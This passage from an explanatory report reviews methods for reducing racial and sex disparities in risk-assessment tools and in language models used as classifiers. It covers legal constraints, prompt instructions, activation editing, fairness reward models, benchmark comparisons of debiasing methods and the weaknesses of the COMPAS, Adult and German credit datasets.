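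The results from industry are better. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. Engineers list the features that matter instead of defining every subgroup, and the program repeatedly trains decision trees that take the previous round's score as an extra input, stopping when results on held-out data no longer improve. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple method that fits one S-shaped curve to the scores, on 24 of 27 models. Those comparisons measured model performance, not whether demographic groups fared more equally. Meta also has far more data than any county, so a court with a few thousand cases would do better to try ordinary calibration first and then check the subgroups.

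### Race and sex at the moment of decision

A court that sets thresholds by race classifies defendants by race, so the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment applies. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces how judges have interpreted the clause. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law is not invalid simply because it affects a larger share of one race, although such an effect is relevant. Other decisions require the government to treat similarly situated people alike. A race-blind tool with unequal false positive rates is therefore easier to defend in court than one that equalises those rates with separate thresholds.

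When a government openly classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2023 when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. To justify different thresholds by race, a county would probably need evidence of specific past discrimination, such as proof that its own police made biased arrests, and thresholds that matched the size of the distortion. A gap in false positive rates is unlikely to be enough, since unequal base rates can produce one without discrimination.

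Courts scrutinise classifications by sex less strictly than those by race, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some state regulations list sex among the permitted risk factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to use gender because it improved accuracy. That reasoning would not obviously cover separate thresholds for men and women, which usually reduce accuracy in order to equalise errors. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ended race-norming, explicitly prohibits different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

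A single threshold treats people with the same score the same way, but the same score may not mean the same risk if police arrest one group more readily. This is a good objection to a single threshold when there is evidence that arrest patterns distort the scores, and by how much. It does not justify choosing whatever group thresholds make the error rates equal.

Some methods avoid using the protected attribute when making decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the best rules for that case, and *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) predicts group and outcome together from the other features. This may not help much legally, because a judge could see little difference between reading a defendant's race in a file and estimating it from a postcode. Multicalibration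 is easier to defend legally, since its subgroups need not involve race.

European law protects personal data, but Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other systems and to the organisations that use them, so developers need to check which wording applies to them.

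The argument for the exception is that nobody can measure a racial gap without data on race. But a database of ethnicity or health records can leak or be used for other purposes, so the conditions are strict. A developer who reweighs a training set and then deletes the sensitive column can meet them fairly easily. Meeting them with group thresholds is harder, because the court would need the same information about every new defendant for as long as it used the tool.

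## Reducing disparities in language models used as classifiers

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, after training on a very large body of writing. It becomes a classifier when someone gives it a written case and a question with two possible answers. A prompt might list a defendant's age, current charge and prior convictions, and ask whether police will rearrest this person within two years, yes or no. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, so the user can also obtain a score:

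score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A court could set a threshold on this score, as it could with any other risk tool, but a score of 0.7 often does not mean a 70% chance of the predicted outcome. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared the scores of two models with recorded outcomes on 31 datasets. The scores often ranked people well but were consistently too high or too low.

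Reweighing is seldom possible for language models. It requires a group and an outcome for every training record, and most of a language model's training text has neither. The company that trained the model also rarely lets customers see that text or retrain on a weighted version of it. Customers can fine-tune some models, which means continuing the training on records they supply, and they could weight those records. Most users can change only the prompt and how they use the answers. If the developer has published the model's weights, users can also change the model's internal calculations.

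### Changing only the name, race or sex

The usual test comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied this test to Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They used 70 yes-or-no decisions, from granting parole to approving a refund, in which "yes" always favoured the person. They wrote each decision for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. Without debiasing, Claude was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to for people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the prompts implied them through names instead of stating them.

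Since the rest of the prompt stays the same, any difference between the answers must come from the words that changed. The test therefore detects direct use of race or sex, and researchers can run it without knowing which answers are correct. But it cannot measure error rates. The earlier one-feature tool, which uses only the length of a criminal record, passes because changing the name never changes its decision. Yet it flags 36% of the people in group A who are not rearrested and 9% of those in group B.

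The test can also miss proxies that the researchers hold constant. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead of the person. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and changed the location on each one to a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small models denied the originals significantly more often than the altered copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where one Llama model denied 55% of the originals and 34% of the altered copies. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, so the proxy was very obvious. They also left out credit scores, which may have made the neighbourhood matter more.

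The fourth model, Mistral, denied both versions at almost the same rate, but the listed reasons differed. Among Hispanic applications in New York that it denied in both versions, the reason was "Other" for 51% of the originals and 8% of the copies. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that, and a test that compares only decisions would not detect the difference.

Results also depend on what researchers ask the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for matched résumés. The estimates averaged 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, which also used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in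 only one of four acting as a senior expert.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would call each candidate for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of résumés with typically Black and White names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage explain the reversal. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is the study's only evidence that earlier models favoured White names.

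### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In the 2023 study, Tamkin and colleagues added sentences to the prompt that said discrimination was illegal, or that asked Claude to decide as if the prompt left out the person's protected characteristics. They measured bias as a shift in the log-odds of "yes", where a shift of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. The best instructions cut the average shift to about 0.15, and the new answers correlated with the old ones at about 0.92. The instructions therefore kept the overall pattern of decisions largely intact, but the study could not test whether the decisions were good because the hypothetical cases had no correct answers.

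Anti-bias instructions did less well in later tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that the instructions worked on simple hiring prompts, then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the racial gap in Mistral's interview rates grew from 2 points to 11, and the commercial models Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

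Every bias that appeared favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in the company description was the cause, but removing it made little difference. Their prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so real hiring prompts could produce different gaps.

The mortgage study tried several instructions too. One told the model to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. Another cast it as a fair lending examiner and warned that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

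| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

No instruction helped every model. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each developer used in training, which may have weakened the instructions.

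The average gap between groups can also shrink while decisions about individuals get worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared each answer with the one the same model gave when race and sex were absent from the prompt. GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by an average of 3.9 in log-odds. Telling it to ignore race and sex raised the difference to 4.6, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised it to 9.2, even though these instructions mostly reduced the average gaps between groups.

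Christian and Mazor's solution is to remove the details and send the case to a fresh copy of the model. The stated race then cannot affect the answer, but other details may still reveal the person's race, as with the redacted police reports in California.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Between the prompt and the answer, a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates prompts about Black people from prompts about White people, and remove the difference. Karvonen and Marks do this as follows:

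1. Run the model on many prompts that differ in race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. For every word of a new prompt, at every layer, replace the activations v with v − (v·u − b) × u.

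If the White average is 3 along the direction and the Black average is 1, the edit sets every word's value along that direction to the midpoint, 2, and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers do the same for sex.

They found the directions using Anthropic's artificial cases and tested them on real résumés with the realistic company details. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, a kind of clue that did not appear in the artificial cases. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. The reduction in gaps is the best result for any remedy on paired prompts, but the edit requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of GPT-4o or Claude could not use it.

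The directions do not always carry over to new tasks. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, cut the bias of Google's Gemma model by 37% to 57%, but found that an apparently harmless change to the prompt's format could change how the model represented race. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a related method significantly reduced bias in seven of eight tests but failed on COMPAS data. The paper suggests that it failed because other features in those records correlate strongly with race. This is plausible, because an edit that hides a defendant's race leaves the number of prior arrests unchanged.

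*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasing an attribute does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute can be entangled with information the task needs, and that incomplete erasure can give false confidence. Passing a test on paired prompts can also give false confidence. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found three models that treated paired prompts equally but whose internal signals of race grew stronger from layer to layer. In two of them, artificially changing that signal could reverse decisions. This shows that those two models could use race, but not that they would on ordinary prompts.

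### Selecting fairer reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can sample several of these chains of reasoning for one case and take a majority vote on the answer. This often improves accuracy, but many of the chains can repeat the same stereotype. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) instead gives more weight to chains that a second model scores as fair.

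To train this second model, they generated 255,000 reasoning steps on questions designed to elicit stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of the steps as biased, but its labels are rough. On a sample of steps, it agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. Since most steps are unbiased, much of that agreement would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.23 with the humans, and the humans scored 0.61 with each other.

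For a new case, the method samples 32 chains, scores every step between 0 and 1, and averages the scores in each chain to get r. The weight of that chain's vote is

w = exp(r/τ) / sum of exp(r/τ) over all chains

where a lower τ gives fairness more influence. In one COMPAS case, a chain that relied on the defendant's limited record scored 0.93 and concluded "low risk". Another chain cited the defendant's race as a risk factor, scored 0.70 and concluded "high risk". With τ at 0.2, the first counts 3.2 times as much as the second, so eight chains like it would outvote 24 like the other.

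The researchers compared the resulting predictions with records of whether defendants reoffended within two years. They report that the gap in false positive rates between African-American and White defendants fell by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy. With Mistral, a model whose reasoning was not in the training data, accuracy rose by more than 10%. The combined gap in error rates also shrank, but the gap in true positive rates was wider than under a simple majority vote.

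These results are promising, but the main test used a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with prompts that included the defendant's race. None of the baselines left race out of the prompt, which would also have stopped most explicit appeals to race. The results are reported as gaps and overall accuracy, so they do not show whether the method helped African-American defendants or narrowed the gaps by making outcomes worse for other defendants. The model card lists high-stakes decisions as outside the intended use.

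More fundamentally, the method can only penalise bias that appears in the reasoning text. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their method is likely to miss such subtle bias. The method also counts every reasoning step equally, so one chain that mentioned a racial statistic and then set it aside scored slightly lower than one that used it. Longer reasoning may also create new disparities. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reports settings in which reasoning created about five times as many mismatches between paired decisions as it removed.

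### Tests against recorded outcomes

Most evidence for instructions and activation editing comes from paired prompts, which cannot show whether these remedies improved decisions. Apart from Hall and colleagues' work, the main tests against recorded outcomes concern another prompt-based remedy, choosing which solved examples to include in the prompt. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) gives each group a different proportion of positive examples, which raises or lowers that group's selection rate. Like separate thresholds, this requires knowing the person's group when the decision is made.

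Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight ways of choosing or altering examples with eight conventional debiasing methods. The table shows some of their results for race on COMPAS records, where the language model is GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Accuracy | Racial gap in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, no remedy | 65% | 29 points |
| Conventional models, average of eight remedies | 64% | 12 points |
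| Language model, no examples | 64% | 61 points |
| Language model, balanced examples | 61% | 55 points |
| Language model, examples with flipped labels | 44% | 24 points |
| Language model, best search for fair examples | 60% | 11 points |

In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's callback rates for paired Black and White names differed by only 0.6 points. The tasks differ, but the contrast shows that a good result on paired names is weak evidence about gaps between real groups. Flipping the labels of the examples narrowed the gap but made the predictions worse than chance. An earlier study, *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023), also found that flipping labels reduced GPT-3.5's gaps but greatly reduced its accuracy. The search for fair examples did better, but its accuracy averaged over the two outcomes was only 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

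Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and three other stronger models, but only on census income data, and the conventional methods still did better on average. They also found that earlier studies of language models looked more favourable partly because their test sets had equal numbers from each group and outcome. On a sample with the natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates was more than twice as large. Fine-tuning on all the training records did better than choosing examples, but was not significantly fairer than conventional methods.

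All these tests used old records, and the outcome recorded for COMPAS is rearrest, an imperfect measure of reoffending. None of them followed people whose cases a debiased language model had decided. A later section covers research comparing a language model with judges on data from Dane County, Wisconsin.

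## What benchmark comparisons of the methods found

Researchers who propose a debiasing method usually test it against a few others on one to three datasets. Each paper uses its own data, models and measures, so it is hard to choose among the several hundred methods. A few larger studies have compared many methods side by side.

### Twelve methods on eight tasks

The widest comparison comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They count 17 methods, but these are really 12, three of which they ran in several settings. Their eight tasks each pair a dataset with a protected attribute, such as COMPAS records with race. For each task they trained seven models, from logistic regression to neural networks, and repeated everything on 50 random splits of the data. They then counted how often debiasing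 made a statistically significant difference:

| Measure | Result of debiasing |
|---|---|
| Predictive performance, average of 11 measures | Worse in 53% of cases |
| Accuracy alone | Worse in 66% |
| Fairness, average of four gaps | Smaller gap in 46% |
| Statistical parity difference | Smaller in 59% |
| Equal opportunity difference | Smaller in 52% |
| Average odds difference | Smaller in 50% |
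| Difference in overall error rates | Smaller in 24% |

The 46% figure averages over four gaps, which can make the methods look worse than they are at their intended task, because many aim to reduce only one. For example, when the researchers tuned reject-option classification to statistical parity, it worsened both that gap and accuracy in only 1% of runs, but it worsened both the average odds difference and accuracy in 23%. For a developer who has already chosen a measure, the row for that measure is more useful, as are the methods built for it.

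To judge whether a smaller gap was worth the lost accuracy, Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a tool that compares each method with a deliberately crude alternative. The alternative replaces a random share of the original predictions with the most common outcome. In the worked example most people are not rearrested, so replacing half the predictions means clearing half the defendants without looking at their scores:

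| | Original tool | Half the predictions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A flagged | 50% | 25% |
| Share of group B flagged | 30% | 15% |
| Statistical parity difference | 20 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy | 68% | 64% |

A method that halves the gap should therefore keep accuracy above 64%, or it is no better than clearing people at random. Fairea's result still depends on the fairness measure used. The higher threshold that the vendor tried for group A closes the gap in the share flagged and raises accuracy to 69%. Fairea would class that as an improvement in both fairness and accuracy, even though it opens a gap in true positive rates.

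By this test, reweighing did best. In 77% of runs it either improved both fairness and performance or narrowed the gap with less loss of performance than the crude alternative. One setting of calibrated equalised odds did so in only 13% of runs and worsened both fairness and performance in 68%. Learned fair representations narrowed gaps most often, in 71% of cases, but caused a statistically significant and large drop in performance in 89%.

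Across all the methods, fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of runs. If changes in fairness and performance were independent, a method with no effect would also make both worse in about a quarter of runs by chance. The 25% is based on individual runs and includes tiny changes, while the 46% and 53% include only statistically significant ones.

No method was best in every scenario. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then trains for accuracy and fairness together, had the best result most often, in 30% of scenarios, including ties. Optimised pre-processing, which randomly alters features and labels according to learned probabilities, came first in 77% of scenarios using the COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute, but in none using the census or German credit data. Good results on one dataset are therefore not a safe basis for choosing a method for another.

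### Unprocessing

Equalised-odds post-processing came first in only 4% of scenarios in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but Cruz and Hardt reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same basic idea. The version Chen and colleagues tested changes yes-or-no predictions at random, which wastes the information in the scores, as the lottery in the worked example did. Cruz and Hardt instead set thresholds on the scores, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

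They also argue that earlier comparisons made two errors. First, researchers usually required post-processing to bring the gap in error rates to exactly zero, while allowing rival methods to leave a gap of a few points and keep more accuracy. Second, they compared methods that had been applied to different base models. If one team applies its method to a strong model and another team post-processes a weak one, the first will look better even if its debiasing adds nothing.

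Unprocessing is their remedy for unequal base models. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on a dataset, some with a fairness method and some without.
2. Unprocess each model, by choosing the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy and ignoring fairness. For a model trained under a fairness constraint, this roughly undoes the constraint and shows how good the underlying scores are.
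3. Select the one model with the highest accuracy after step 2.
4. For each permitted gap r, find the group thresholds on that model's scores that give the highest accuracy, subject to the condition below.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

The condition in step 4 applies to every pair of groups a and b:

| TPR(a) − TPR(b) | ≤ r and | FPR(a) − FPR(b) | ≤ r

Suppose one vendor sells a standard tool with 70% accuracy and a 15-point gap between groups, and another sells a debiased tool with 67% accuracy and a 5-point gap. Neither tool is better on both measures. If the second tool reaches only 68% accuracy when its thresholds are reset to ignore fairness, its underlying scores are less predictive than the first tool's. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the first tool should then give at least 67% accuracy with a 5-point gap.

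Cruz and Hardt checked whether this holds in practice by training 11,000 models in 11 settings. Ten settings came from five prediction tasks in the 2018 American Community Survey, such as income and health insurance coverage, each run with four racial groups and again with two. The other used a survey of medical spending. The datasets ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million records. In every setting, thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Finding the thresholds usually took seconds once the scores were available, whereas the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model.

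The other methods can still be useful. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have produced better scores. A developer should therefore include such models among the candidates and set the thresholds afterwards.

Hardt co-invented the post-processing method that performed best, and Cruz co-developed FairGBM, one of the five fairness methods it was compared with, so each had a stake in a different method. Their code and results are public.

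The finding applies only to tabular data and equal error rates, not to image classifiers or calibration. It also depends on having scores close to the best possible. Theorists have constructed cases in which thresholds do worse than other methods. None appeared in these tests, but the results on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, were very noisy. A more basic obstacle for courts is that the best-performing method requires each defendant's race, so a court that cannot lawfully set thresholds by race has to choose among the methods that performed worse.

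### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap and a stable accuracy figure leave open whether anyone is better off. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen and colleagues looked at each group separately. They ran eight methods on 44 tasks, of which 32 involved one protected attribute and 12 involved two. They coded the favourable prediction as positive, so the selection rate below is the share of a group predicted to have, for example, good credit or no reoffending. The figures are averages over the 32 tasks with one attribute:

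| Method | Selection rate, favoured group | Selection rate, other group | True positive rate, favoured group | True positive rate, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |

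The favoured group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of comparisons and rose in 7%, while the other group's rose in 64% and fell in 3%. This pattern held for all eight methods. With two attributes, selection rates usually fell for the best-off of the four subgroups and rose for the worst-off.

One group gains while the other loses, but the changes don't cancel out, so Chen and colleagues' term for this, a "zero-sum game", is loose. Fair-SMOTE raised one group's true positive rate by 8 percentage points and lowered the other's by 4, while adversarial debiasing lowered one group's selection rate by almost 3 points and raised the other's by less than 1. The groups also differ in size, so equal changes in percentage points can affect very different numbers of people.

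Debiasing has had worse results on images and text than on tabular data. According to Chen and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues found that debiasing image classifiers lowered performance for every group, especially the best-off, and Maheshwari and colleagues found that methods for image and language tasks harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. This is probably because large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, the overfitting problem described earlier. The tabular models had an average training error of 9%, and debiasing changed their predictions for new people much as it did for the people in the training data.

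Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid harming anyone by applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the real data with one trained on a counterfactual copy. Accuracy was about the same as when they applied it to everyone, but the statistical parity gap was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks, because the favoured group's rate of favourable predictions no longer fell.

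The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 when both groups were debiased. Chen and colleagues say that in predicting recidivism the increase requires no additional social resources. That claim is doubtful, because a favourable prediction in this setting means treating someone as low risk, and if some of the additional people go on to offend, their victims are harmed.

### The objection to levelling down

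Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field practises "strict egalitarianism by default". Most fairness measures capture only the gap between groups, so harming the better-off group can improve the score as much as helping the worse-off one. In cancer screening, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group where its model works well. This would leave more people undiagnosed without improving the health of anyone in the other group.

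Besides the harm to patients, they argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity between groups and contributes to stigma. They also argue that it wastes interest in algorithmic fairness that could have gone into improving the worse-off group's outcomes. But they object only to losses that benefit no one else, so they don't count it as levelling down if a programme with 500 places gives some of them to a group it had overlooked and others lose places as a result.

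Some egalitarian philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reply that an outcome can be better in one respect without being better for anyone. On this view, equality and welfare both have value in themselves, so levelling down can improve equality and still be wrong overall. This is a good defence of caring about equality, but it does little to justify levelling down, because even someone who accepts it would seldom want a hospital to miss more cancers for the sake of equality.

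A more practical reply is the earlier argument that equalised odds gives the system's operator a reason to improve it for the worse-off group. This could justify a temporary loss if the operator really bears the cost and can improve the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, partly because developers do not measure or report what would be needed to justify it.

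They propose "minimum rate constraints" instead, which set a floor for every group without limiting the gap between groups. Suppose a court requires the tool to clear at least 80% of the people in each group who are not later rearrested. Group B is already at 83%, so nothing changes for it. Group A is at 60%, and the vendor's higher threshold would bring it to 82%. However, the tool would also clear 90 more people in group A who are later rearrested, and someone has to justify setting the floor at 80% rather than 70% or 90%.

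### Accuracy costs in public programmes

When a programme has a fixed number of places, giving more to one group leaves fewer for others, but the programme need not become less effective. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this on the school crowdfunding, school dropout, housing inspection and mental health outreach problems described earlier. Each model ranks cases by risk, and the agency helps those at the top, such as 500 people in Johnson County or 10,000 students in San Salvador.

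The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates while keeping the total number of places the same. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to do. In Johnson County, the original models had reached White people who needed help at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people who needed it. The adjustment made the two rates nearly equal. Across the four problems, precision changed by no more than one percentage point.

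An example suggests why. Suppose the county moves 50 of its 500 places from one group to another, and the people who lose places have a 50% risk of returning to jail while those who gain them have a 48% risk. On average, the programme then reaches one fewer person in need, and precision falls by 0.2 points. Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people just above and just below the cut-off on a short list are often about equally likely to need help.

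They warn that the loss of accuracy could be larger where a programme selects more people or where the model predicts much worse for one group. Small group size was also a problem in Johnson County, where results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more from one period to the next.

These findings are compatible with the earlier estimate that equalising false positive rates in Broward County would increase violent crime. The county was choosing whom to jail and selected a large share of people, and the earlier study measured crimes prevented instead of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues say that punitive decisions require more attention to false positives. Their result is good evidence that an assistance programme can equalise its reach across groups with little loss of precision, but it provides little evidence about bail.

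Lamba and colleagues later compared more methods on the same four problems. Group thresholds consistently removed the disparity. Many of the other approaches, including six ways of resampling the records and a constraint during training, gave inconsistent results. The researchers left out the reductions method because the Fairlearn version gives only yes-or-no answers, and an agency with 500 places needs a ranking. Their conclusion agrees with Cruz and Hardt's and is based on data from actual programmes. The same three researchers also ran the earlier policy study, so the two studies are not independent.

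### Effects on other attributes and on individuals

Most comparisons debias for one protected attribute at a time. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured what happens to the attribute that nobody was trying to fix. They reduced the gap by sex, for example, and then checked the gap by race in the same predictions:

| Method | Other gap widened | Widened significantly and by a large amount |
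|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | 88% of scenarios | 63% |
| Reject-option classification | 85% | 68% |
| Reweighing | 49% | 3% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 23% | 3% |
| Average of 11 methods | 58% | 29% |

The left-hand column includes changes too small to matter, so a method with no effect on the other attribute would score about 50%. The more informative right-hand column shows serious side effects for some methods and almost none for others.

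Reject-option classification does badly because, when it targets sex, it widens the gap by race. It favours women near the cut-off over men. Many of the people near the cut-off are White women and non-White men, since each has one characteristic that the model favours and one that it does not. The method therefore helps many White women and harms many non-White men.

The percentages can vary considerably even between similar datasets. Debiasing for sex widened the racial gap in 74% of scenarios on medical survey data from 2015, but in 48% on the following year's data from the same survey. Developers therefore have reason to check how debiasing for one attribute affects the others on their own data.

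They can also debias for both attributes together. Chen and colleagues measured the largest gap between any two subgroups. For example, if White men, non-White men, White women and non-White women have selection rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the gap is 30 points. Reweighing by subgroup narrowed this gap in 90% of scenarios. MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness. It narrowed the gap in 98% of scenarios, although the same four researchers had developed it. Reject-option classification narrowed it in only 7%.

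Accuracy fell by an average of 2.4% when the methods handled two attributes, compared with 2.1% for one. The F1 score, which here averages precision and recall for both outcomes, fell by 1.7% instead of 0.8%. Reporting only accuracy would have missed most of the additional loss in performance.

Good group averages can also conceal large differences between individuals, and some debiasing methods, such as separate thresholds and lotteries, create such differences.

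Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, developed a way to search for the worst cases in a neural network. They hold a person's other features fixed, run through the possible combinations of protected attributes, and count how many clearly different scores the network produces:

k = number of distinct score levels across all K combinations of protected attributes

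If a network ignored race, sex and similar attributes, changing them would leave a person's score at a single level (k = 1). For one network trained on census income data, with 90 combinations of these attributes, the search found people whose scores could fall at about 18 different levels (k ≈ 18) when only these attributes changed. Comparing group averages might not reveal this, because higher scores for some members of a group can offset lower scores for others.

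Cases this extreme were rare, with only about four of the 2,245 discriminatory cases in one benchmark reaching the maximum of 19 levels. Using the cases to correct the network cut the number of discriminatory cases to about 770. Because the search looks for the worst treatment a network could give, it does not show how often real applicants receive that treatment, or that narrowing group gaps makes it more common. Developers can still run the search after debiasing as a check that the usual group measures do not provide.

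### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on tabular methods comes from a few old datasets. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three. These are the most familiar:

| Dataset | Records | Source | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 1994 US census data | Income above $50,000 |
| German credit | 1,000 | Credit records from 1973 to 1975 | Good or bad credit risk |
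| COMPAS | 6,167 | Broward County, Florida, 2013 and 2014 | Reoffending within two years |

The Adult dataset is large enough for many purposes, but its $50,000 income cut-off is in 1994 dollars, and predicting who earns more than that does not correspond to any real decision, such as one a bank or employer would make. If a method narrows the gap between men and women in predicted income, it is hard to say who would be treated better as a result.

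The German credit dataset has more basic defects. A test set of 30% of the records contains 300 people, about 90 of whom are bad credit risks, and comparing groups divides those 90 further. Cruz and Hardt also point out that the way the data encode personal status makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. The 2022 comparison and *Software Fairness Dilemma* both nevertheless use the dataset to test debiasing by sex, so their results for that task describe a gap between groups that the data do not correctly identify.

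Cruz and Hardt also left out COMPAS, citing work by Bao and colleagues (2021) and others that found severe problems with how the data were gathered, including measurement bias and label leakage. Label leakage means that the inputs contain information about the outcome, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be at a real hearing. Measurement bias undermines the comparison between methods because a benchmark treats the recorded outcome as the truth. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a method that corrects for this will appear less accurate than one that reproduces the distortion.

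*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* evidently used ProPublica's two-year file without correcting the data-processing error described earlier, which inflated the reoffending rate. Its version of the file has 7,214 defendants and the uncorrected rate of 45.1%. The error affects any measure that depends on the base rate, including precision and the performance lost in reaching parity.

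These weaknesses affect much of the evidence above. COMPAS and German credit supply four of the eight tasks in the 2022 comparison and 24 of the 44 in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. Dropping these two datasets would probably change the overall percentages, but the published averages don't show by how much or in which direction.

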